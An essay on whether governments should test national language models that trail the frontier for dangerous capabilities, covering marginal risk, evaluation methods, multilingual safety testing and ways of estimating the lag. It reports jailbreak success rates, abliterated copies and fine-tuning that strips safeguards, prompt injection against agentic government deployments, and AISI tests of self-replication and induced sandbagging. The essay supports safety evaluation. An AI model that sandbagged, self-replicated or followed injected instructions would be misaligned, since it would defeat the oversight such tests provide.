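# Should governments test national language models that trail the frontier for dangerous capabilities?

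## National models, the frontier and dangerous-capability tests

A national model is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that a state funds, commissions or supports with computing power so that the country has one of its own. Governments want such models to translate official papers, help with research, serve local languages and avoid depending on a few foreign companies. Most national models are weaker than the best American and Chinese systems. The question is whether governments should still test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning those that let a model help substantially with severe harm, chiefly cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or action outside human control.

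One view is that light checks are enough. Anyone seeking a model's help with a weapon or a cyberattack can already download a stronger one for free, so a weaker national model barely changes what that person can do. The few people who know how to run serious tests would also be more useful testing other things. On this view, the risk that matters is marginal risk, the extra expected harm a model causes compared with what people could already do without it.

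The opposing view is that a model's rank is a poor guide to its danger. A model a year behind the best can still be good enough to help someone cause severe harm. Users can make it more capable after release by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples they choose), and its developer may catch up before the government can build a testing team. A government that waits until its model looks dangerous will therefore have no team ready to test it.

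The developer of a model called Beam has used the first argument. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning models anyone can download. On the chemistry part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, Beam scored 62.4%, against 78.2% for GLM-5.3 and 77% for Kimi K3, both Chinese models. The developer also cited tests of Beam's refusals and of its work as an agent, a trial with human participants, and a third-party evaluation. The trial and the third-party evaluation found no gain over a comparable open model. Beam's marginal risk may well be tiny, but establishing that took something close to a full evaluation.

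The frontier is the set of most capable models in existence at a given date, whoever built them. A sub-frontier model is one measurably weaker than the frontier at the date of its own release, so a sub-frontier model of 2026 may outperform the frontier of 2024. The lag is the time between the release of a frontier model and the release of a follower with about the same measured capability. The hazardous threshold is the level of capability at which a model would materially help someone cause severe harm. This level does not move just because the frontier does, so a follower with a constant lag will eventually reach any threshold that the frontier has already passed.

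### Capabilities and safeguards

Most of the national models in this dispute are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run or modify the models. This makes it important to distinguish capability tests from safeguards tests. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities. A safeguards test measures how well the developer's trained refusals, filters and user monitoring prevent the model from giving harmful help.

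*FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability tests, gives separate scores for how well a deployed service blocks harmful requests and how severe the content is when an answer gets through. The two scores can move in different directions. *FUSE* covers releases from March 2023 to August 2026. Between the earliest and latest of these releases in each family, the blocking score rose from 65.3 to 96.3 for OpenAI's GPT models and from 60.2 to 73.3 for those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Severity did not fall in either family. In Anthropic's Claude family, severity rose from 69.33 to 77.96 while blocking reached the top of the scale, partly because of a filter at the gateway, outside the model.

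Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without any such gateway. The model's built-in refusals do not last long either. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) accept in *Apertus*, the technical report on the first version of Switzerland's national model, that further training can undo any guardrail they build in, and they leave resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) to whoever deploys the model. A good safeguards score is therefore weak reassurance for such a model, and governments have to rely mainly on the capability test.

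### What a dangerous-capability evaluation consists of

Much of the public information about testing methods comes from AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and South Korea has its own institute. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google policy fellow writing for the think tank CEPA, also lists Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Kenya, Australia and the EU among the founders of an international network that dates from 2024, and says Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since. The British institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, so it cannot block a release. It relies on developers to give it access and to fix the problems it finds. Granados Hernández reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute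 found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them. The institute also does not certify models as safe. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it changed its name in February 2025, calls the science too young for that.

An evaluation starts from a risk model, which sets out who might do harm, how, and at which step a language model would help. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the testers write prompts as a beginner would, or take them from recorded sessions with beginners. Ideally they also decide in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold. They then build tasks and measure how well human experts, novices or older models do on them, because a model's score of 45% is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as a specialist's score of 40%.

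The testers then try to bring out the most the model can do, a step called elicitation. They rework the prompts, adjust settings, give the model tools such as web search, fine-tune it, and break its safeguards if those get in the way. If they try too little, the model looks safer than it is, and Britain's AISI conceded that it was far from being able to claim that it got as much out of a model as a motivated attacker might. Finally, the testers run each task several times (usually ten in AISI's published results) and score the answers by hand or with a second model that follows an expert's marking scheme.

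Many cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Success is easy to score, and the difficulty can run from novice work to problems that demand ten years' experience. Cyber ranges are harder and more realistic tests, in which the model has to carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, frontier models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and about half the time by the end of the period.

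The biology and chemistry tests begin with knowledge and progress towards practice. The British institute has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on which specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In longer tasks, the model writes a full laboratory protocol and graders mark it out of ten; a mark under five means that an essential component is missing. The institute had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory to check whether the marks were valid.

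The most expensive test measures uplift, the improvement in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when a model helps. Testers give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare their results. In one such study of protocols for recovering a virus, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a large effect on writing a protocol, but carrying one out in the lab also takes other skills.

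Autonomy tests assess what a model might do without human direction. Testers set long software tasks, simplified AI research tasks, and simplified self-replication tasks, in which a model has to get copies of itself running on other computers. The success rate on self-replication tasks set by the British institute, AISI, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI also checks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test. Some models could sandbag when told to, but AISI had seen no evidence of models sandbagging or replicating themselves spontaneously.

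AISI described three tiers of testing, and not every model goes through all of them. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual elicitation and some probing by experts. The top tier, with full expert red-teaming (specialists attacking the model and its safeguards) and sometimes human trials, can take several weeks. A light check stays at or below the bottom tier, using only a computing-power threshold, a general benchmark score or a short automated test. A full evaluation has expert-built tasks, serious elicitation, repeated runs and, where needed, human trials. AISI left open how often a light check misses what a full evaluation would catch, and much of the case for light checks depends on the answer.

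The British institute also had to choose which models to test, and in its first year it chose those likely to match or surpass the state of the art, using training compute as a rough guide. It admitted that this could miss other risky systems. Most national models trail the frontier and so fall outside such a rule, which means the sponsoring state will probably have to test them if anyone does.

### National models outside Korea

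Governments sponsor national models in several ways. In the United Arab Emirates, the Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute builds the Falcon models, and in 2023 it released an open-weight version with 180 billion parameters. Japan's National Institute of Informatics leads LLM-jp, which released an open model with about 172 billion parameters in 2024. India subsidises processors for private developers such as Sarvam AI. South Korea's ministry of science selected a consortium that built A.X K1, an open-weight model with 519 billion parameters, reportedly on the consortium's own processors, as Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push* describes.

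Switzerland's Apertus is the case where one can follow the testing step by step. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first version came out in September 2025 as two open-weight models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers estimate that training the larger one took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) beyond the original 15 trillion, which would bring the total to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same compute per token. Users have to accept terms and leave an email address before downloading. The Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, states that the model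 comes without an output filter.

Apertus's developers tested the first version's weapons knowledge themselves, on a jailbroken copy. They looked for usable instructions for making chemical and other indiscriminate weapons at home, and found fragments that a layperson might believe but nothing more useful than other quickly accessible sources. They then gave the model procedures that experts recognise as dangerous. It responded with generic safety warnings and did not identify any of the procedures as a possible route to a weapon.

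The second round was more thorough. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe tests in five languages on the release candidates and on "abliterated" copies, which had their tendency to refuse removed. They gave early access to a private security firm, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, and to two laboratories of the Swiss defence department: the Cyber-Defence Campus for overall risk, and Spiez Laboratory for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Switzerland is not on CEPA's list of countries with a safety institute, so this is also an example of a state using testers it already had. The project made the release decision itself, with its own safety lead recommending for or against.

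The abliterated copies produced realistic-looking weapons recipes, but none was sufficient for assembly at home or added to what is on the web. The security firm found the model of limited use to a cyber attacker, far less useful than other common open-weight models, and too unreliable at producing structured output to automate an attack. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 56.9% on WMDP as a whole. These results fit the light-checks view rather well.

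The tests have gaps, however. The team left biological weapons out of its threat model because making them takes specialised equipment, and treated such tests as a matter for frontier models. That may be a fair guess about a model of this size, but the team did not test it. The team reports its manual tests under nine headings, none of which concerns autonomy. The developers also have legitimate reasons to fix the weakness that held the model back in cyber, since businesses want reliable structured output too, and better tool use was among the selling points of version 1.5. One of the project's leaders says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models", but the same announcement promises steadily expanding capabilities. Public AI, which hosts the model internationally, expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years", and the 2026 results will not apply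 to that model.

The first Apertus report gives scores for several other publicly backed models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests on which a lower score means that fewer attempts succeed. EuroLLM, a 22-billion-parameter model with EU funding, scored 8.0, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM scored 7.0. Three other 7-billion-parameter models scored higher: Spain's Salamandra (14.5), Italy's Minerva (33.9) and Germany's Teuken (45.3). The larger Apertus model scored 31.9. HarmBench tests safeguards, so these scores don't rank the models by how dangerous they are. A model may answer a request for help with a weapon without offering anything useful.

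### Why Chinese models serve as evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes GLM) are private companies that built their models as commercial products, so these are not national models in the strict sense. But the models trail the American frontier and have open weights, which makes them the closest thing to national models with a substantial public record of government testing. Governments have tested them more than any other lagging models.

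They also set the standard of comparison. If marginal risk depends on what people can already download, it depends largely on what the latest GLM or Kimi can do, and Beam's developer made that comparison. Drawing conclusions about a national model from DeepSeek takes more care. These companies are strong, fast followers, and their record shows how quickly a capable developer can close a gap, but a university consortium in Switzerland may not close it as quickly. A dangerous result for a DeepSeek model is direct evidence about a national model only once the national model has reached about the same measured capability.

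## Marginal risk: the case for light checks

Supporters of light checks argue that stronger models are free to download and that a rational attacker will use the strongest. They conclude that a weaker national model adds almost no harm, so testers, who are scarce, should work elsewhere.

A government can usually confirm easily that models stronger than its national one exist. LG AI Research built K-EXAONE for a South Korean government programme, and when the company unveiled it, the model ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models on a general intelligence index, according to Digital Today. That was a good result for a national model, but an attacker could still have chosen any of the six open-weight models ranked above it.

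The rest of the argument depends on marginal risk, a concept that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed for open-weight models in general in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An open language model can give accurate information about pandemic-causing pathogens, but so can the internet, and researchers who don't state their point of comparison may disagree completely about whether the model is dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step analysis. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete study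 may still be right, but it doesn't show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

They also worked through two cases. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security holes automatically, since attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. They assumed that better models would not shift the balance dramatically towards attackers. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let those with no skill make them of a specific person, on a phone or a laptop. This case counts against the idea that only the strongest tool matters, because an easier tool added harm even though skilled users could already do a great deal with Photoshop.

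NTIA, the US Department of Commerce's telecommunications agency, used the same approach in its July 2024 report on open weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from other technologies or from AI models outside the report's scope, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. And it had to come from future open models, beyond the risk from those already released. The last condition is roughly the argument for light checks on national models.

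But NTIA, one of the main official sources for this argument, was deciding whether to restrict the release of weights, and it wrote that the comparison with released models matters most for policies that impose such restrictions, which testing does not. The agency also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that evidence of danger might arrive only after release. In announcing the report, NTIA (2024) both embraced openness and called for active monitoring. According to the summary in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency asked for something like a testing staff, with experts employed by the federal government and officials who would develop benchmarks and track the lag between closed and open models.

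Developers, including Beam's, have since used the argument for their own models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) come closest to a general rule for weaker models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the company behind GLM. They want the most intensive evaluation for open releases that exceed the closed frontier, but only "lighter-touch measures such as simplified evaluation and community and industry self-governance" for releases well below the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* gives another reason for lighter checks on such models: the risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, whereas a frontier model may bring unfamiliar ones.

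### The argument as a sum

The harm that a new model adds through misuse can be written as:

Added harm = Σ N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

The sum runs over groups of attackers. N is the number of people in a group, p₁ is each person's chance of success with the new model, p₀ is the chance with the best alternative, and H is the harm from one success. If the alternative is better, attackers can ignore the new model, so a negative difference counts as zero.

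Suppose there are 1,000 attackers and all of them can get a stronger open model. Then the national model adds no expected successes. If instead 50 of them can use only the national model, and it raises each attacker's chance of success from 0.02% to 0.06%, it adds 50 × 0.0004 = 0.02 expected successes, or about one more chance in fifty of a successful attack. If a success would kill 1,000 people, that is 20 expected deaths. These numbers are invented, but they show that the added risk depends heavily on whether there are attackers who can use only the national model.

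A trailing national model might add risk by helping people who lack the hardware to run a stronger one. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so someone with a single graphics card can't just use the top model on a leaderboard. But small foreign models are also available, and a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for everyone else.

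A domestic model might also add risk by giving some people better help in their own language. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested ten models on multiple-choice questions about six countries, each in the local language. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 95% of the Norwegian questions correctly, compared with 61% for a Swedish model built for the Nordic languages. A Thai model scored 45.8% in Thai, slightly below a general-purpose Chinese model of about the same size. In Korean, however, the Korean company Naver's model scored 72%, well ahead of the large models from France's Mistral (57%) and China's Alibaba (56%), though behind GPT-4o (88%), which is closed. The models are now old and the questions concerned history and culture, so the results only hint at which model would give a Korean speaker the best help with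 a weapon. Still, they are a reason to hesitate before assuming that nobody would get better help in their own language from a domestic model.

The last step of the argument, about where to use scarce testers, depends on how much harm a model could add and on whether anyone would act on the test results. Suppose a new open model at the frontier raises each of the 1,000 attackers' chances of success by 0.01 percentage points. It adds 0.1 expected successes, five times as many as the national model in the example. But while a government can delay a national model that it pays for, its findings might have only a one-in-ten chance of stopping the harm from a foreign company's model. Testing the foreign model would then prevent 0.01 expected successes, half of what testing the national model could prevent. The British institute has persuaded OpenAI to fix problems, so influence abroad isn't always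 that weak, though a small country's institute would probably have less.

### When the stronger model is closed

The argument that stronger models are already available works only if those models are open-weight. The best American models are closed, so their filters and monitoring stay in place and their developers can withdraw them, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Even AI Frontiers accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an otherwise equal closed one. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger threshold for open models should be set at a lower level of capability, and that testers should judge these models by what a well-resourced user could get out of them after fine-tuning.

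Someone who compares a national model with the closed frontier is using the wrong p₀ in the sum. A closed model might give an attacker a 0.5% chance of success if it answered every request. But if its filters and monitoring stop nearly everyone, the attacker's real chance with it is far lower, and a weaker open model that offers 0.06% may be the best option available.

Supporters of light checks can repair the argument by comparing national models only with open ones, as Beam's developer did with GLM and Kimi. This version holds as long as the best open models stay ahead in the abilities that matter. That depends on a few companies continuing to publish their weights, and at least one of them has become more careful. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai, citing dual-use risks, first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the full weights only when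 its safety evaluations were complete. If such companies kept their strongest models closed, the best open models would stop improving while national models continued to advance. A national model might then add risk even if it was no closer to the frontier than its predecessor.

### Small steps that add up

Raman and colleagues object to judging each open release against the open models before it. They call this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy", because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose regulators approve any model that raises the total risk by 5% or less. Ten models that each raise it by the full 5% would increase the total by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single comparison would show more than 5%. If the regulators had measured from the original starting point and allowed a rise of 50%, the ninth model would have failed.

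The worry is common among people who study company safety policies. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes a "boiling frog" effect, in which precautions erode gradually, and a faster version, in which one company relaxes its precautions and many others follow at once. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes about "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare a new model with a world that has only the technology of 2023, or with one that already contains the riskiest models released so far. The paper's review of company policies found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they mean.

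It is less clear that weak national models contribute to the creep in the baseline. A model that is behind the best open model in every relevant ability does not raise the baseline, no matter how many such models are released. The companies at the front of the open-weight field raise it. A national model does so only if it is ahead in some particular ability, or if "about the same as existing models" means a few per cent better.

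A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, makes the more basic complaint that marginal-risk reasoning is anti-cooperative. Developers should be coordinating so that nobody builds a model with unacceptable risks, but it gives each of them a reason to carry on. If two open models are equally strong, each adds nothing given the other, so both developers can truthfully say that their own model made no difference, even though together the models may add a great deal. This is a real defect when the models are equals. It matters less for a national model that is clearly weaker, because Kimi K3 would still be available if every such model in the world were withdrawn.

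A government can keep both baselines. It can compare a release with existing models to see whether the release adds risk, and with models from a fixed date to see how much risk has built up and what its defences must handle. If a developer runs the same tasks on each new version, the second comparison takes little extra work. The Frontier Model Forum worries that fixed baselines could handicap developers whose competitors take fewer precautions, but that concern applies to using the baseline to block releases, not to keeping a record. Raman and colleagues suggest a sensible use for such a record, which is to treat a small, detectable rise in capability as a reason to look harder, without calling it intolerable.

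### A baseline that nobody has tested

Saying that a model is no more dangerous than DeepSeek's is not much help if nobody knows how dangerous DeepSeek's is. Companies have often released these baseline models with little testing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models without the kind of evaluation that had accompanied a similarly capable release a few weeks earlier. Marginal risk is also hard to measure. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a chapter of the 2024 report, called quantifying it "extremely difficult". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. More than a year later, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still failed to compare models systematically with existing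 ones, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still called it unclear how much risk open-weight models would add compared with closed ones.

The marginal risk argument can hold, at least in principle, even if no one has tested the baseline model, because it depends only on the difference between the two models. If Kimi K3 is at least as good as the national model at everything an attacker needs, then the national model adds no risk, however dangerous Kimi K3 is. Raman and colleagues reply that unmitigated risk elsewhere is no excuse for taking similar risks oneself. That may well be right as a standard of conduct for a government, but it doesn't change how much risk the national model adds.

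The practical difficulty is showing that the higher-ranked model is "at least as good at everything an attacker needs". A general ranking is only indirect evidence of this. A national model that has learned a lot from its country's own scientific literature could be behind on average but ahead in some branch of chemistry. Ruling that out requires running the same dangerous-capability tests on both models with equal effort.

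Comparisons between models depend on how much effort goes into testing each one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares OpenAI's open-weight model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for misuse and left the other three as they were. This was a cautious choice because it makes OpenAI's model look more dangerous by comparison. A national developer could easily do the opposite and make its own model look safer, by testing it without fine-tuning and comparing the result with scores that a well-funded institute had worked hard to get from a Chinese model. Institutes could reduce this problem by testing the leading open model thoroughly and sharing the tasks and method, so that each country had only its own model left to test.

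### Safeguards in other languages

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with it in Korean or Kiswahili. If so, comparing models using only English prompts could give the wrong result for most of the people a national model is meant to serve.

The best evidence comes from *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports a joint exercise by the safety institutes and similar offices of Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Singapore's institute led the exercise and gave prompts in ten languages to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (the version with 27 billion parameters). The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick the model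 into ignoring its instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts, though some languages had only part of the set. A third model judged every answer, and human annotators checked its verdicts and overruled those they disagreed with.

An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's (the institutes did not reveal which was which). Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8% for one model and about 14% for the other.

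The automatic judge was unreliable in several languages, disagreeing with the human annotators about 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway, which the judge accepted. This weakens the case for light checks, because a short automated test in the national language would probably rely on a similar judge. The figures themselves have sizeable errors, because they come from a single run per language, most languages had few annotators, and literal translations sometimes made little sense in the local culture.

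The exercise also tested whether a model's cyber ability changes with the language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reports that Britain's institute ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each task in each language, for a total of 800 runs. It also ran a French set of 13,000 cybersecurity prompts ten times. The network published lessons about method and warned readers not to treat the tests as judging whether any model was safe to release.

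None of the five categories in the larger part of the exercise covers biological or chemical weapons, so a government can't learn much from it about the harms at issue here. If anything, the results support light checks, because when a strong foreign model is easier to jailbreak in Korean than in English, a Korean-speaking attacker has an even better alternative to the Korean national model.

However, developers of national models have sometimes neglected safeguards. Chae and colleagues combined ten harmful requests with 75 jailbreak templates and tried all 750 prompts on each model. The attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time against Llama 3, a small model from the American company Meta, and between 32.2% and 73.6% of the time against models from smaller companies with a mainly domestic market. Two of those models, the Thai one and the Nordic one, were adaptations of Llama 3, and their developers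 had apparently weakened its safeguards while training it on the local language. More recent national models may do better. By LG's own figures, K-EXAONE averaged 97.83 on a Korean safety test, against 92.48 for OpenAI's open-weight model and 66.15 for Alibaba's Qwen3. These differences matter mainly for people who use a model without modifying it, since a determined user can remove the refusals from any open-weight model.

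### Harm through failure

Besides helping attackers, a national model can cause harm by making mistakes when a government uses it in a tax office, a hospital or a military planning system. The model's weakness is reassuring about misuse, but it adds to this risk. The extra harm is the number of times the office uses the model, multiplied by the difference between its failure rate and that of whatever the office would otherwise use, multiplied by the harm per failure. Suppose a ministry translates a million documents a year. If the national model makes a serious mistake in 0.3% of them and the alternative in 0.1%, the ministry gets 2,000 extra serious mistakes a year. A stronger open model on the internet doesn't prevent any of them unless the ministry uses it.

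The harm also grows with use. GovAI gives the example of models that offer bad health advice, which cause more accidents as more people use them. Tse and colleagues stress that moving a model to a new setting can change its risk considerably, even if its capabilities stay the same. When many applications share a model, a flaw in it appears in all of them, and a correction reaches only the users who install it. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safety training.

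Poor command of the language is a likely cause of failure. In the joint exercise, invented facts and gibberish were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in the larger languages. A model built for a particular language may still be poor at it. Chae and colleagues asked native speakers to rate how well the models' answers fitted Norwegian culture. The Nordic model scored 1.8 out of 5 and GPT-4o scored 5, though the whole study had only 15 raters.

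A supporter of light checks could fairly answer that all this calls only for ordinary acceptance testing before the ministry signs the contract, without specialists such as virologists. The ministry can also switch off a model on its own computers, whereas nobody can withdraw published weights. But failure and misuse become harder to tell apart once the model can read email, search databases or run commands, because an outsider could then hide instructions in a document and have the model carry them out with the ministry's permissions. The joint exercise tested roughly this kind of weakness with jailbreaking prompts that used 16 different techniques, and the safeguards were weakest against them. The outsider's access to stronger models doesn't change this risk, because the ministry's model is the one that can reach the ministry's files.

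## How far behind the frontier lagging models are

To find out how far its model is behind the frontier, a government has to test many models on the same tasks, turn the results into a measure of ability, and work out when a frontier model first reached its own model's level. The choices made at each step can change the estimate by months. Estimates of the lag for the best open Chinese models of 2026 range from about two months to about eight.

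### From test scores to months

CAISI, the American testing centre, uses a method based on item response theory, which comes from the study of exams. When a group of students answers a set of questions, the pattern of right and wrong answers shows both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI (2026) treats language models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

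p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together to best match the results.

Under this formula, a model's odds of success, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). If we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out and only the difference in ability θ remains. A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten.

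DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model that CAISI tested in April 2026, scored 800 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high as V4's. On a task that V4 solves 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), GPT-5.5 has odds of about 3.5, or a 78% chance of success. On a task that V4 solves 5% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 43% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true ratio of the odds is probably between 11 and 18.

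A patient user can make up for much of a 14-fold difference in odds by trying repeatedly. If attempts are independent, seven tries with V4 at a task it completes 20% of the time give a 79% chance of at least one success, about the same as one try with GPT-5.5. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that lacks a piece of knowledge will lack it on every try, and a hacker may not get seven tries at a guarded network. Still, a low score is less reassuring when an attacker can fail without consequences.

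The last step is to convert points into months. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also plots the American and Chinese frontiers over time. It counts a model as part of its country's frontier if the model has a higher ability than every earlier model from that country (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It then fits a straight line through the frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering. In the V4 evaluation, this method also put the American frontier roughly eight months ahead.

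If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the frontier rose 460 points in about eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. At that rate, a 28-point error in V4's score would change the lag by only about two weeks. But the frontier rose faster towards the end of that period. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 999, so the frontier gained about 200 points in the first six months and 260 in the next eleven weeks. A follower that stays the same number of months behind can therefore fall further behind in ability when the frontier speeds up.

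For the same reason, a follower with a short lag can still be far from today's best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this point using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. The lag measures how long ago the frontier passed the follower's level, not how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's present level.

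### Eight months or two for DeepSeek V4 Pro

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The results were different on CAISI's nine benchmarks. The following table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, except for PortBench, which gives partial credit and is reported as an average score.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
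|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (moving software to another programming language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
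| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 did much worse than the American models on hacking, PortBench and the ARC puzzles, none of which DeepSeek had included in its report. The tasks in PortBench and the ARC set are also not public, so a developer can't easily train on them. On science and mathematics V4 was close to Opus 4.6, and slightly ahead on four of the five tests.

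V4 was about level with a model from February on these science tests, even though its overall lag is eight months. The tests may be too easy to separate the models, since all three score above 90% on some of them, and a difference of two points on FrontierScience is within the margin of error. Either way, the overall lag is a poor guide to how much V4 could help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon.

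The pattern also fits the statistical model somewhat poorly. The statistical model assigns each AI model a single ability, so Opus 4.6 should have about three times V4's odds of success on every task, including mathematics. The mathematics tests are small (OTIS-AIME has 30 problems), but V4 scored higher on all three. V4's score of 800 is better read as an average of strong mathematics and science and weaker hacking and software work. CAISI gives its five domains equal weight, so cyber counts for one fifth of the overall score, even if a government cares mainly about cyberattacks.

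CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts well. In a publication from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue more generally for explicit statistical models of benchmark results, partly because such models show how hard each task is and where the variation comes from. That is a good reason to model the results, but it leaves open whether one number per AI model is enough.

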